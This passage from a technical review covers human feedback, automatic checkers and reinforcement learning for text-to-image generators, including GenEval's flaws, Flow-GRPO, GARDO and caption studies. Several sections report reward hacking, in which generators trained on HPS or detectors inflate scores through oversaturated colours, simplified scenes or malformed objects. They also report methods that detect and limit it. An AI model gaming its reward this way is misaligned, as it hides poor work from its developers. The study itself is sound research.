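| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval was roughly right about the older generators but scored the newer ones much too low. It also ranked some of them wrongly, placing Gemini six points behind Qwen-Image when people found the two about equal. One reason is that GenEval's detector was trained on ordinary photographs, which mostly show dining tables from above with chairs or people around them, so it can fail to recognise a table that a newer generator draws differently. The rule for positions causes other errors. For example, GenEval is likely to reject an image of a suitcase under a table because the two objects overlap. When the generators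 received longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, people judged up to 96.7% of the images correct, so the test can no longer distinguish well between the best models.

These errors would cancel out in a comparison of the same generator before and after training if they stayed constant, but training against a detector can change them. GenEval passed 75.4% of Gemini's images, while people judged 93.1% correct, so it can have passed at most 81% of the correct ones. Flow-GRPO nevertheless raised the much weaker Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95 on GenEval. To score that high, a generator must draw the right objects in a way the detector recognises. Some of the increase therefore probably doesn't reflect better alignment, though Bhatnagar's human checks suggest that much of it does. The 2.6-point GenEval gain from ReFL on FLUX.1-dev is harder to interpret, because GenEval's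 score for that generator differs from people's by ten points.

Developers have started to rely on GenEval less. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the report on an open image generator, gives its GenEval scores for reference only, citing a substantial gap between GenEval and human preference. Kamath and colleagues offer a replacement with 800 harder prompts, including one for seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. The best generator they tested got everything right for 35.8% of the prompts that people checked. The new checker, Soft-TIFA, asks a vision-language model about each element of the prompt and combines the answers. Its AUROC against human labels was 0.945, compared with 0.924 for asking one question about the whole prompt.

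Saxon and colleagues (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, found that several checkers based on vision-language models did not significantly outperform CLIP score, especially on errors that generators make naturally. Newer checkers agree with people more often but still have trouble with relations between objects. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), the Gemini model used as a judge disagreed with the human consensus on 168 of 1,200 items, and about half of the disagreements involved combinations of objects or relations between them. *GenOlympiad* (2026) reports 95.3% agreement with people on 365 questions. But on 117 questions that required finding specific evidence in the image, a vision-language model asked directly, without a separate step to find the evidence, agreed with people only 68.4% of the time.

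### What Janus-Pro learned from each reward

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same generator, Janus-Pro, with different rewards and tracked what changed. DeepSeek released Janus-Pro in versions with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The model builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text, instead of removing noise. Each training run lasted about 3,000 steps.

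One reward was HPS, a preference scorer trained on human choices. The HPS and aesthetic scores rose at first, while the scores for correct objects and matching the prompt fell. After about 1,200 steps, the scores began to collapse. The images had vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and objects were more often malformed or misplaced. Lee's team had also seen oversaturation and some loss of fidelity.

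Two other rewards measured alignment. Grounding DINO is an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present, and ORM is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. When trained on either one, the generator drew simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. Its score on the training reward rose, but its preference and aesthetic scores fell. A detector can easily recognise one large object in a plain picture, so a generator can raise the detector's reward by leaving out the rest of the scene.

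All of the rewards left structural defects in the images, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, the team collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such a defect. It then counted how often each scorer scored the image without the defect higher, with a tie counting as half a correct answer.

| Scorer | Correct | Tie | Wrong | Accuracy |
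|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS was no better than guessing, and the aesthetic score was higher for the defective image in more than half of the pairs. The detector was only slightly more accurate than HPS, but it gave both images the same score in 71% of pairs and usually scored the better image higher in the rest. So the detector neither rewards a bent racket nor prevents one. ImageReward was the most accurate of the three preference and aesthetic scorers, perhaps because its annotators had marked malformed bodies and prioritized fidelity.

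### Did alignment still improve?

The training looks better in Hong and colleagues' results on separate benchmarks than in their account of reward hacking. The WISE benchmark tests whether a generator can work out what a prompt implies. Given "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", for example, the generator should draw mooncakes. GPT-4o rates each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. The next table includes T2I-R1, an earlier method that combines four rewards.

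| Reward | 1B consistency | 1B realism | 7B consistency | 7B realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| ORM | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.59 |

On the smaller model, consistency rose from 0.242 to between 0.29 and 0.34 under every reward. Realism rose too, which is surprising if every reward left the model producing defects. The baseline may have been poor enough that images with some defects were still an improvement. A model can therefore exploit a reward and improve in alignment during the same training run.

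The results for the larger model support this reply less. HPS alone lowered its consistency from 0.434 to 0.416 and its realism from 0.547 to 0.475, while the detector and ORM raised consistency by only about 0.01. The smaller model's results were similar on a second benchmark, which uses fine-tuned language models to score how well an image matches its prompt. The baseline scored 0.506, HPS left the score almost unchanged at 0.507, and the detector and ORM raised it to 0.537 and 0.542.

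HPS, the reward in this comparison that came from human preferences, had the least reliable effect on alignment. The detector and ORM, which were trained or built to recognise what is in an image, improved alignment more consistently. This suggests that what people are asked to judge matters a great deal. However, GPT-4o and other models produced all of these benchmark scores, so human raters might have reached different conclusions.

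### Combining rewards and detecting defects

One remedy is to combine rewards with different weaknesses. A generator may raise HPS by exaggerating the colours, but that will not raise its score from a detector. On the 7B model, HPS and the detector together raised consistency by 0.044, although when used alone, one had lowered it and the other had raised it by only 0.011. Hong and colleagues still saw oversaturated colours and defects in the combined runs, since neither reward penalised them enough.

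Combining rewards can also slow training. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a generator to write legible text with a reward that was 80% text accuracy, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward. Its text accuracy improved much more slowly than with a reward based on text accuracy alone.

ArtifactReward addresses the defects directly. Hong and colleagues gave a vision-language model an instruction to look for unintended flaws, and used about 200 labelled images to improve the wording automatically. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no" when asked whether the image has such flaws:

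ArtifactReward = P(no) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

ArtifactReward's accuracy of 0.80 on the 202 pairs may be too favourable if some of those images were also used to choose its wording. The training results are separate evidence that it works. Adding it to the other rewards raised realism on WISE by between 0.05 and 0.19 in every comparison. Consistency changed much less, by between roughly zero and 0.03. On the 7B model, HPS with ArtifactReward reached a consistency of 0.426, still slightly below the untrained model. Removing defects makes images look better, but it doesn't ensure that they show what the prompt asked for.

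Kim and Sim instead train on slightly altered images, so that tiny pixel changes cannot inflate the reward. In support, they found that larger drops in the HPS reward after a tiny change to the image went with lower PickScore and ImageReward values during training (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67). Their full method also alters the generator's weights slightly. Used with AlignProp, the full method raised PickScore on DrawBench to 21.51 instead of letting it fall to 20.98, and raised ImageReward to 0.268 instead of −0.033.

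HPS, the reward used in training, also ended much higher, at 29.59 instead of 25.12. If the method only blocked exploits, this score should have fallen or stayed level. The method probably also improved the optimisation, so the results do not show how much reward hacking it prevented. Kim and Sim acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from other reward models and that their human study of 17 people was too small to be conclusive.

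### Penalties and loss of diversity

Training on a reward can also make a generator's images for the same prompt too similar. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring images more common, and if one composition scores slightly better than the rest, the generator can come to produce little else. People who judge one image per prompt would not notice this, and a reward model that scores each image separately cannot detect it.

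A KL penalty limits both this loss of diversity and reward hacking. He and colleagues show its effect by applying the formula for the ideal generator, which DPO also uses, to two images:

ratio of two images' probabilities = their ratio in the baseline × exp(difference in reward / β)

Suppose a defective image and a good one are equally common in the baseline, but the reward model wrongly scores the defective one 0.2 higher. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, the defective image becomes 7.4 times as common as the good one. With β at 0.5, it becomes only 1.5 times as common. But the stronger penalty also weakens correct preferences. If the good image correctly scores 0.2 higher, its advantage falls from 7.4 to 1.5 too.

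GARDO, the method from He's team, therefore applies the penalty only to suspicious images. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that scores lower on the training reward, and compares this with the average share that scores lower on the aesthetic score and ImageReward. If an image ranks much higher on the training reward than on the other two, the generator may be exploiting that reward. GARDO penalizes only the 10% or so of images with the largest difference. It also periodically replaces the baseline in the penalty with a copy of the current generator, so that the penalty does not keep pulling the generator back to where it started.

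A third part of GARDO rewards variety. The generator makes 24 images for a prompt, and a vision model, DINOv3, turns each into a list of features. In group-relative training, an image gets a positive weight if its reward is above the group's average. GARDO multiplies each positive weight by the distance between that image's features and those of the most similar image in the group. A high-scoring image that resembles another therefore counts for less than one with the same score that looks different. Negative weights stay unchanged, so the generator gains nothing from making strange images that score badly.

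The team also found that the standard calculation contributes to hacking because it divides the difference between each image's reward and the group average by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.500 and 0.502 therefore produce weights of −1 and 1, just as rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 would, so a meaningless difference affects training as much as a large one. Leaving out the division helped somewhat, but was not enough on its own.

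The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 training steps with GenEval as the reward. HPSv3 is a newer version of HPS, and diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt.

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
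| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Training without a penalty gave the highest GenEval score but reduced diversity by 29% and lowered both preference scores. The team describes the images as noisy, with blurred backgrounds. An ordinary KL penalty prevented the damage, but the GenEval score was much lower after the same number of steps. GARDO kept the full GenEval gain and recovered most of the lost HPSv3 score, though that score stayed below those of the baseline and the run with the ordinary penalty. Its gain in diversity is less certain, because the diversity measure appears to use the same DINOv3 features that the training rewarded.

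A run with text accuracy as the reward gives clearer evidence about alignment, because GenEval was not part of its training. Without a penalty, the generator got better at writing the requested words, with text accuracy rising from 0.58 to 0.93, but worse at drawing the requested objects, with its GenEval score falling from 0.63 to 0.52. GARDO reached a text accuracy of 0.92 with a GenEval score of 0.65, so the loss was avoidable, at least as far as GenEval can measure it.

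Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, apply the reward only in the middle denoising steps and add a term that encourages variety. They argue that the early steps have little connection to the final score, and that training on the late ones mainly exaggerates details. To check for reward hacking, they compared methods at the same aesthetic score, the reward used in training, and found that theirs did better on measures of fidelity and diversity. This is fairer than comparing methods after equal training time, when one could seem to resist hacking only because it had optimised the reward less.

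## The view that better prompt alignment does not need human feedback

Several of the reinforcement learning runs that showed reward hacking used no human feedback. Their rewards came from an object detector or a text reader, and the generators still got better at what those programs tested. These results support the view that the improvement in prompt alignment since 2023 did not require human judgements. A program can count the dogs in millions of images at little cost, and the attractiveness of a picture does not affect the count. Other researchers have replaced human labels with an AI model's labels, corrected images without training, or improved the captions used in pre-training.

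### Making a flow model random

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with rewards from automatic checkers. It applies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from language models, to flow models.

The team first had to make the generator's steps random. After the starting noise is drawn, a flow model's predictions determine every later step, so the same noise always gives the same image. Reinforcement learning requires the generator to try different steps, and it uses the probability of each one.

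The team changed the sampling program and left the model itself alone. At each step, the program moves in the predicted direction as before, removes a little extra noise, and adds fresh random noise in its place. If t is the share of noise in the current image, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and d is the size of the step, the rule is

next image = current image + d × direction − (σ²d / 2t) × estimated noise + σ√d × fresh noise

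where σ sets the amount of randomness. Suppose the image is half noise, σ is 0.7 and d is 0.1. An ordinary step would reduce the noise from 0.50 to 0.40. The new rule reduces it to about 0.35 and then adds fresh noise with a spread of 0.22. Independent noises add as squares, so the total is √(0.35² + 0.22²), or about 0.41, and the match gets closer as the steps get smaller. At every stage, the images have almost the same distribution as before, but chance now affects the route to each one. Each move follows a normal distribution, so the program can calculate its probability and the KL penalty much as DPOK does.

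With too little randomness, the generator explored few alternatives and improved slowly, while too much made the images so poor that they earned no reward and training failed.

The team also trained with only 10 denoising steps instead of the 40 in normal use, which made training more than four times faster. These images had blurred details and shifted colours, but this did not lower the final reward, probably because the method compares images only with others made the same way.

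### Scoring a group of images

For each prompt, the program generates 24 images, scores them, and turns the scores into weights:

weight = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

For example, if one image in a smaller group of four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct image gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong image gets −0.58. Training makes the denoising steps that led to the correct image more likely and those that led to the wrong ones less likely. Lee's reward-weighted training would instead have given the wrong images small positive weights.

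The group's average replaces the second network that some methods train to predict the reward, as Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026) explain in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*. It also gives rare successes more weight. A single correct image among 24 gets a weight of 4.8, while each correct image gets only 0.2 if 23 of the 24 are correct.

If all 24 images for a prompt fail and get the same reward, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The method therefore still depends on the baseline succeeding occasionally. A baseline that succeeds 5% of the time will produce at least one correct image in 71% of groups of 24, but one that succeeds 1% of the time will do so in only 21%.

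Partial credit reduces the problem. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) uses an all-or-nothing reward, where an image scores 1 if it passes every GenEval check and 0 otherwise. Flow-GRPO scores counts with

reward = 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested

so three dogs instead of four earn 0.75. For prompts about colour or position, an image earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for the right colour or position. For written text, the reward is 1 minus the number of single-character corrections needed, divided by the length of the requested text. A sign with "STEP" instead of "STOP" earns 0.75.

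### Results with automatic checkers

The team generated its training prompts with GenEval's own templates, removed any that matched the test prompts, and used more of the kinds that the baseline found difficult. GenEval scores rose on every task:

| Task | Share of training prompts (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 41 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 29 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Two objects in two colours | 18 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
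| Colour | 6 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Two objects | 6 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| One object | 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Overall | | 0.63 | 0.95 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.84 overall on GenEval. The gains in counting and position are further evidence that the architecture was not the main obstacle, at least for the small numbers of objects in the benchmark's prompts.

In a separate run with text accuracy as the reward, accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.92. The prompts all asked for a sign with certain words on it. Accuracy here is the average of a reward that gives partial credit, so a generator that got one letter in twelve wrong on every sign would also score 0.92.

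Both runs used the same checker for training and testing, which favours the trained model. Bhatnagar's human checks support much of the GenEval gain. However, picking the best of 16 images from the original model achieved nearly the same gain without training.

The KL penalty limited the side effects. The GenEval run that used it raised ImageReward on DrawBench prompts from 0.87 to 1.03. Without the penalty, ImageReward fell to 0.44, and the GenEval score was no higher than with it.

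Liu's team also tried the same kinds of reward with other training methods, including DPO, reward-weighted training, and supervised fine-tuning on the best image in each group. Flow-GRPO beat them all by a wide margin, and reward-weighted training did not improve over time. Comparing Flow-GRPO's results with those of Lee's experiment is therefore misleading, since much of the difference may come from the algorithm. A fair test of human feedback must keep the generator and algorithm the same and change only the reward.

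### The same generator trained on human preferences

Liu's team ran part of this test by training a third model with PickScore. Its preference scores rose, but the team did not report GenEval or text accuracy for this model. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, tested all three released models on every measure:

| Reward used in training | GenEval | Text accuracy | CLIP score | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
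|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.285 | 22.34 | 0.85 | 5.36 |
| GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.293 | 22.51 | 1.06 | 5.32 |
| Text accuracy | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.290 | 22.41 | 0.95 | 5.32 |
| PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.280 | 23.50 | 1.29 | 5.90 |

With PickScore as the reward, the generator's images became more attractive, but it got worse on GenEval and slightly worse on CLIP score. Its text accuracy rose by nine points, so the effect on alignment was mixed. Both checkers raised CLIP score and ImageReward a little and left the aesthetic score almost unchanged. In these results, a detector worked far better as a reward for improving counts and positions than a model of people's overall preferences.

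The drop from 0.63 to 0.54 may overstate the harm, because training on PickScore clearly changed the style of the images, and GenEval's detector can miss correct objects in an unfamiliar style. Neither team had people check the alignment of the PickScore model's images.

Zheng's team also trained from a weaker starting point, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without classifier-free guidance. Most generators use this technique, in which the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampling program exaggerates the difference. Without guidance, the model scores only 0.24 on GenEval and 0.12 on text accuracy. Flow-GRPO with PickScore raised these scores to 0.54 and 0.60, and DiffusionNFT, the team's own method, raised them to 0.53 and 0.64.

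Training with PickScore can make a poor generator much better at following prompts, but only by about as much as guidance does without any feedback. All three PickScore runs ended at 0.53 or 0.54 on GenEval, whether they started above or below that level. This suggests that the limit comes from what PickScore rewards rather than the training method.

However, this is evidence against only one kind of human feedback. PickScore was trained on overall preferences, while the checkers test only alignment. Lee's team asked people only about alignment, but neither Liu's nor Zheng's team tried a reward model trained on such labels.

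A developer can also combine the two kinds of reward. Zheng's team trained one model on GenEval, text accuracy, PickScore, CLIP score and HPS. It reached 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on text accuracy, with higher PickScore and aesthetic scores than the model trained on PickScore alone. *V-GRPO* (2026) reports similar results with several rewards in about a third as many training steps. Much of this evidence comes from a single generator, because papers such as *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching* (2026) still use the three separate tasks as a standard test.

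### Labels from an AI model

Checkers replace human judgement with a fixed rule. An AI model can instead compare images as a human annotator would, on any quality its instructions describe. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Make Text-to-Image Generative Models Align Better*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, to build a preference dataset called VisionPrefer.

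The team took 179,000 prompts, some typed by real users and some rewritten by GPT-4, and generated four images for each. GPT-4V scored every image on prompt following, fidelity, aesthetics and harmlessness. Comparing the images' average scores gave 1.2 million preference choices, more than any human dataset the team compared it with. The team then trained a reward model, VP-Score, with the same design as ImageReward.

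The next table shows how often each reward model agreed with people's choices in three human datasets:

| Reward model | Labels from | ImageReward's test set (%) | HPD v2 (%) | Pick-a-Pic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | People | 65.1 | 74.0 | 61.1 |
| PickScore | People | 62.9 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| HPS v2 | People | 65.7 | 83.3 | 67.4 |
| VP-Score | GPT-4V | 66.3 | 79.4 | 67.1 |

PickScore and HPS v2 each did best on test data from their own dataset. VP-Score had no such advantage, but it came first on one dataset and close to second on the others. GPT-4V's labels matched human labels about 70% of the time, roughly as often as human annotators agree with each other.

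The team then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with ReFL, using each reward model in turn. For every test prompt, each trained model generated 64 images, its own reward model picked three, and ten people ranked the results. On real users' prompts, the win rate against the original generator was 58.0% with VP-Score, 58.2% with HPS v2 and 57.9% with PickScore. When the team trained directly on the preference pairs, with a variant of DPO, the win rate was 59.0% with VisionPrefer and 59.4% with Pick-a-Pic. Judging from the numbers of wins, each figure is based on a few hundred comparisons, so differences of a point or less are not meaningful.

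AI labels therefore did about as well as human labels at producing images people like. This is strong evidence that a person does not have to make each comparison, but weak evidence about prompt alignment, because the annotators ranked the images overall and the reward model averaged alignment together with three other qualities. The selection from 64 images also makes it impossible to tell how much of each win came from training.

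The method also relied on some human judgement. The team used existing human preference data to compare GPT-4V with two other models and to compare ways of prompting it to judge images. Its judgements matched people's more often when it scored each image than when it ranked images against each other.

### Repairing an image without training

*Divide, Evaluate, and Refine* leaves the generator's weights unchanged and corrects one image at a time. The procedure has four steps:

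1. A language model splits the prompt into separate claims. "A cat and a dog" becomes "there is a cat" and "there is a dog".
2. The generator makes an image, and a question-answering model based on BLIP estimates the probability that each claim is true of it.
3. The program finds the claim with the lowest probability and gives the matching words more weight in the prompt. It can also adjust the noisy image so that the generator pays more attention to the missing object.
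4. The generator makes a new image. The process stops when the average probability reaches 0.8 or after five rounds, and the program keeps the image with the highest average.

People rated images from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and from several correction methods on 4,160 prompts with two to five subjects. They judged 43.7% of the original generator's images to be accurate matches, compared with 74.2% after repair. Changing the weights of words alone raised the share to 70.3%. In direct comparisons, repair won 41.7% of the time and lost 8.2%, with the rest tied. The average time per image rose from 3.5 to 12.2 seconds.

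This is a large gain in prompt alignment, as judged by human raters, on a generator very close to the one in Lee's experiment. Some of it may come from choosing the best of several attempts. The comparison did not include a version that used the same question-answering model to pick from five ordinary images, so the benefit of changing the weights is uncertain. Repair left many errors on the most unusual prompts, where accuracy was 62.9%.

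The paper also explains why human feedback might improve looks more than alignment. Annotators usually choose among a few images from the same generator. If the prompt is difficult, all of the images may be wrong, and people then pick the most attractive one. If each image has a 5% chance of being fully correct, only 9.5% of pairs contain one correct and one incorrect image. When the chance is 44%, about half of pairs do. A very good generator has the same problem, because at 95% the share is again 9.5%.

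The paper's direct evidence is weaker, since its comparison with images from a preference-tuned generator consists only of examples. The explanation also concerns how researchers collect the data, and good-or-bad labels avoid the problem because an annotator can mark every image bad. The paper itself suggests using repaired images in future human-feedback datasets, so that more of the images people choose from are correct.

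### Better captions in pre-training

If thin captions cause many alignment errors, better captions should prevent them before feedback is needed. This was the argument behind DALL-E 3 in 2023. A stronger version appeared in the press in August 2026, when 机器之心's *文生图Scaling新变量，被字节Seed团队发现了* (2026) reported that ByteDance's Seed team had found a new variable that improves image generators. The article was based on a July paper from that team.

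There, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, argue that the information in a caption matters, not its length. To measure this information, they ask a vision-language model how probable each word of the caption is, first without the image and then with it:

information = sum over words of [log p(word given image and earlier words) − log p(word given earlier words)]

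Suppose the caption is "a cup to the left of a plate." Without the image, the model might give "left" a probability of 0.5, and with the image 0.95. The word then adds log(0.95 / 0.5) ≈ 0.64 to the total. A phrase that would fit almost any image adds close to nothing.

The team trained 15 versions of the BAGEL generator on the same images from the same starting point, changing only the captions. Making ordinary prose captions longer hardly changed the training loss. Structured captions, which list each object with its attributes, position and relations in labelled fields, did lower it. Across the 15 versions, the correlation between caption information and final loss was −0.98. The team trained each version only once, but a formula fitted to nine of them predicted the other six closely.

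Alignment also improved, from 46.8 on GenEval 2 with the simplest structured captions to 57.7 with the fullest. Adding the objects' positions raised the score by about two points, and adding depth and relations raised it by another two. The comparison used no human ratings of images.

When the system is used, a language model has to turn the user's short prompt into a structured one, and alignment depends heavily on how capable that model is. With the same generator, replacing a language model of 0.8 billion parameters with one of 397 billion raised the score on GenEval++, another test of alignment, from 46.4% to 86.8%. Many apparent failures to draw what a prompt describes are evidently failures to plan the picture, which a language model can correct.

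The team also built a complete system on a stronger generator, Qwen-Image, and trained a matching system on the same images with prose captions. The structured system scored 72.5 on GenEval 2 and the prose system 56.2. Part of the training for both relied on a vision-language model's verdicts, which the team considered too unreliable to use directly as a reward. In the structured system, the program used the verdicts only to discard doubtful examples, which worked better than training on the scores.

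A version of the 2023 repair method added little to this system. When a vision-language model could criticise each image and trigger up to eight attempts, the alignment rating from another AI judge rose from 9.05 to 9.31 out of 10. The rating for structure improved more, from 7.60 to 8.26.

Better captions are an alternative to human feedback, but they don't explain its results in Lee's experiment or in Diffusion-DPO, where the models with and without feedback training had the same pre-training captions. It is unclear whether feedback would add anything once the captions are good, because none of Chen's controlled comparisons includes a generator trained on human feedback.

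### What checkers and AI judges leave out

The case for automatic checkers is strongest when a program can list and detect everything the user requests, which is not true of many prompts. A detector may be able to find a king, but it cannot tell whether the picture is "elegant", as one real user requested. *Divide, Evaluate, and Refine* gives the example of a prompt for a penguin in a shopping mall on a weekend, where no image could show what day it is. It adds that a single picture may not show whether someone is singing or searching.

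Training on one checker also did little to improve scores on another. The GenEval reward raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.66, and the text reward raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.66. A developer who relies on checkers may therefore need a separate one for each kind of requirement. People can judge whether an image matches any kind of prompt without a new program, although they may disagree about what the prompt means.

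AI judges can assess a wider range of qualities, but several of the most common ones were trained on human judgments. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that PickScore was trained on real users' choices and ImageReward on expert comparisons, and prefers them to CLIP score and aesthetic predictors for this reason. When Zheng's team added PickScore and HPS to its checkers, it was using human feedback that others had collected.

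Even a checker trained without human preferences needs people to test it. Kamath's team used human judgements to find how far GenEval had fallen behind newer generators.

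## Whether the gains carry over to new prompts and objects

Human labellers and automatic checkers can cover only a small share of the prompts that people will type, so training is most useful if its gains extend beyond the training prompts. This is harder the more a new prompt differs from those used in training. Suppose a developer trains a generator on prompts like "four dogs". The easiest test is to generate new images of four dogs. A harder test puts a new object into the same template, as in "four violins". A still harder one uses a new kind of instruction, such as a larger number or a combination of colours and positions. The hardest is a free-form prompt from a real user, which may describe a scene, a style and several requirements at once.

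DPOK's main results come from new images generated for the training prompts, which is the easiest test. They show that the training took effect, but not that the gains carry over to other prompts.

### New objects in trained templates

Lee's team held out only five objects in its 2023 experiment. Liu and colleagues ran a larger version of this test with Flow-GRPO. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval's detector as the reward, using prompts with 60 kinds of object, and tested it on 20 others.

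Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *dFlowGRPO*, did the same with a different type of generator. Their model, FUDOKI, builds an image from 576 tokens, each chosen from a fixed vocabulary. It starts with random tokens. At each step, the network estimates the final token for each position, and the program keeps or replaces the current token with probabilities based on that estimate. These steps are already random, so the team did not need to add noise as Flow-GRPO does. The team estimated the probability of each step by averaging over 24 guesses at the final tokens, and reinforced the steps that led to the better images in each group.

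The table gives GenEval scores on the 20 held-out objects:

| Task | Flow-GRPO, before | Flow-GRPO, after | dFlowGRPO, before | dFlowGRPO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.738 | 0.763 |
| Two objects | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.458 | 0.776 |
| Counting | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.663 | 0.820 |
| Colour | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.723 | 0.793 |
| Position | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.325 | 0.715 |
| Two objects in two colours | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.559 | 0.761 |
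| Overall | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.560 | 0.772 |

Every score rose, and position improved the most in both studies. "Left of" means the same thing for any two objects, so we would expect that skill to carry over to new objects.

The gains were smaller on held-out objects than on trained ones. Flow-GRPO and dFlowGRPO each gained about 32 points overall in their main runs, which held out no objects. In separate runs, they gained 26 and 21 points on held-out objects. This rough comparison suggests that about four-fifths of Flow-GRPO's improvement and two-thirds of dFlowGRPO's carried over.

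FUDOKI barely improved at drawing a single held-out object. That test probably used only 80 images, in which case two more passed than before. About a quarter of the images still failed, either because FUDOKI drew the objects badly or because the detector did not recognise them.

Bhatnagar tested the released Flow-GRPO model on everyday objects outside GenEval's 80 categories. The training reward could not recognise these objects. On 140 prompts, the share of images that passed two automatic judges rose from 67.1% to 92.8%.

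In an earlier transfer test, Black and colleagues used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion v1.4 to raise the LAION aesthetic score on prompts naming 45 common animals. They then tracked the score on 38 other animals and 50 everyday objects. It rose strongly for the new animals and somewhat less for the objects. The score is based on 176,000 human ratings, so the test shows that the effect of human judgements can carry over to new prompts. But those ratings were of an image's beauty, regardless of its prompt.

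For prompt alignment, the team trained on the same animals doing one of three things: riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. A vision-language model, LLaVA, described each image, and the reward was how similar its description was to the prompt. Afterwards the generator could draw "a capybara washing dishes", with a new animal, and "a duck taking an exam", with a new activity. The evidence is sample images, with no alignment scores on new prompts. Nearly all the images also became more cartoon-like during training. The team suggests this happened because pictures of animals doing household tasks are usually cartoons, or because LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily.

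*Towards Better Alignment* (2025) measured alignment on 1,600 images generated from prompts that followed the training templates but were not on the training lists. Adding its method to DDPO gave higher CLIP scores than DDPO alone.

### New kinds of instruction

A generator that has learned to count in general should also improve on numbers it was not trained on. Liu and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO on prompts for two to four objects and tested it on five and six. Accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.48, but the model still got about half of the images wrong, whereas the main Flow-GRPO model scored 0.95 on GenEval's usual counts. The measurement may also be less reliable for larger numbers, since Bhatnagar's automatic judges counted accurately up to five objects but not six or seven.

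Three teams tested generators trained with the GenEval reward on T2I-CompBench++, a wider test of prompts with several requirements. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) modified Flow-GRPO to reuse earlier successes. The method stores the best image it has made for a prompt, along with the denoising steps that produced it, and later puts it into a group of new images for the same prompt. It corrects for the stored image having come from an older version of the generator. On average, the method needed about a third as many training steps to match Flow-GRPO.

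| Category | SD 3.5 Medium | Flow-GRPO | OP-GRPO | FUDOKI | dFlowGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 | 0.845 | 0.464 | 0.553 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 | 0.614 | 0.349 | 0.394 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 | not reported | 0.430 | 0.507 |
| Position in the picture | 0.285 | 0.545 | 0.550 | 0.103 | 0.279 |
| Position in depth | 0.374 | 0.447 | 0.461 | 0.216 | 0.307 |
| Number | 0.593 | 0.675 | 0.682 | 0.378 | 0.437 |
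| Non-spatial relations | 0.315 | 0.320 | 0.319 | 0.285 | 0.292 |

The teams disagree about how new these prompts are. Liu and colleagues describe the benchmark's objects and relations as substantially different from their training data. Wan and colleagues attribute their own gains to the benchmark's similarity to GenEval's prompts in some categories, such as colour, position and number. The scores mostly support Wan's team. Position in the picture, which the GenEval reward trains directly, improved far more than anything else. But shape and depth also improved, and the reward doesn't cover either, so some of the gains did carry over to untrained skills.

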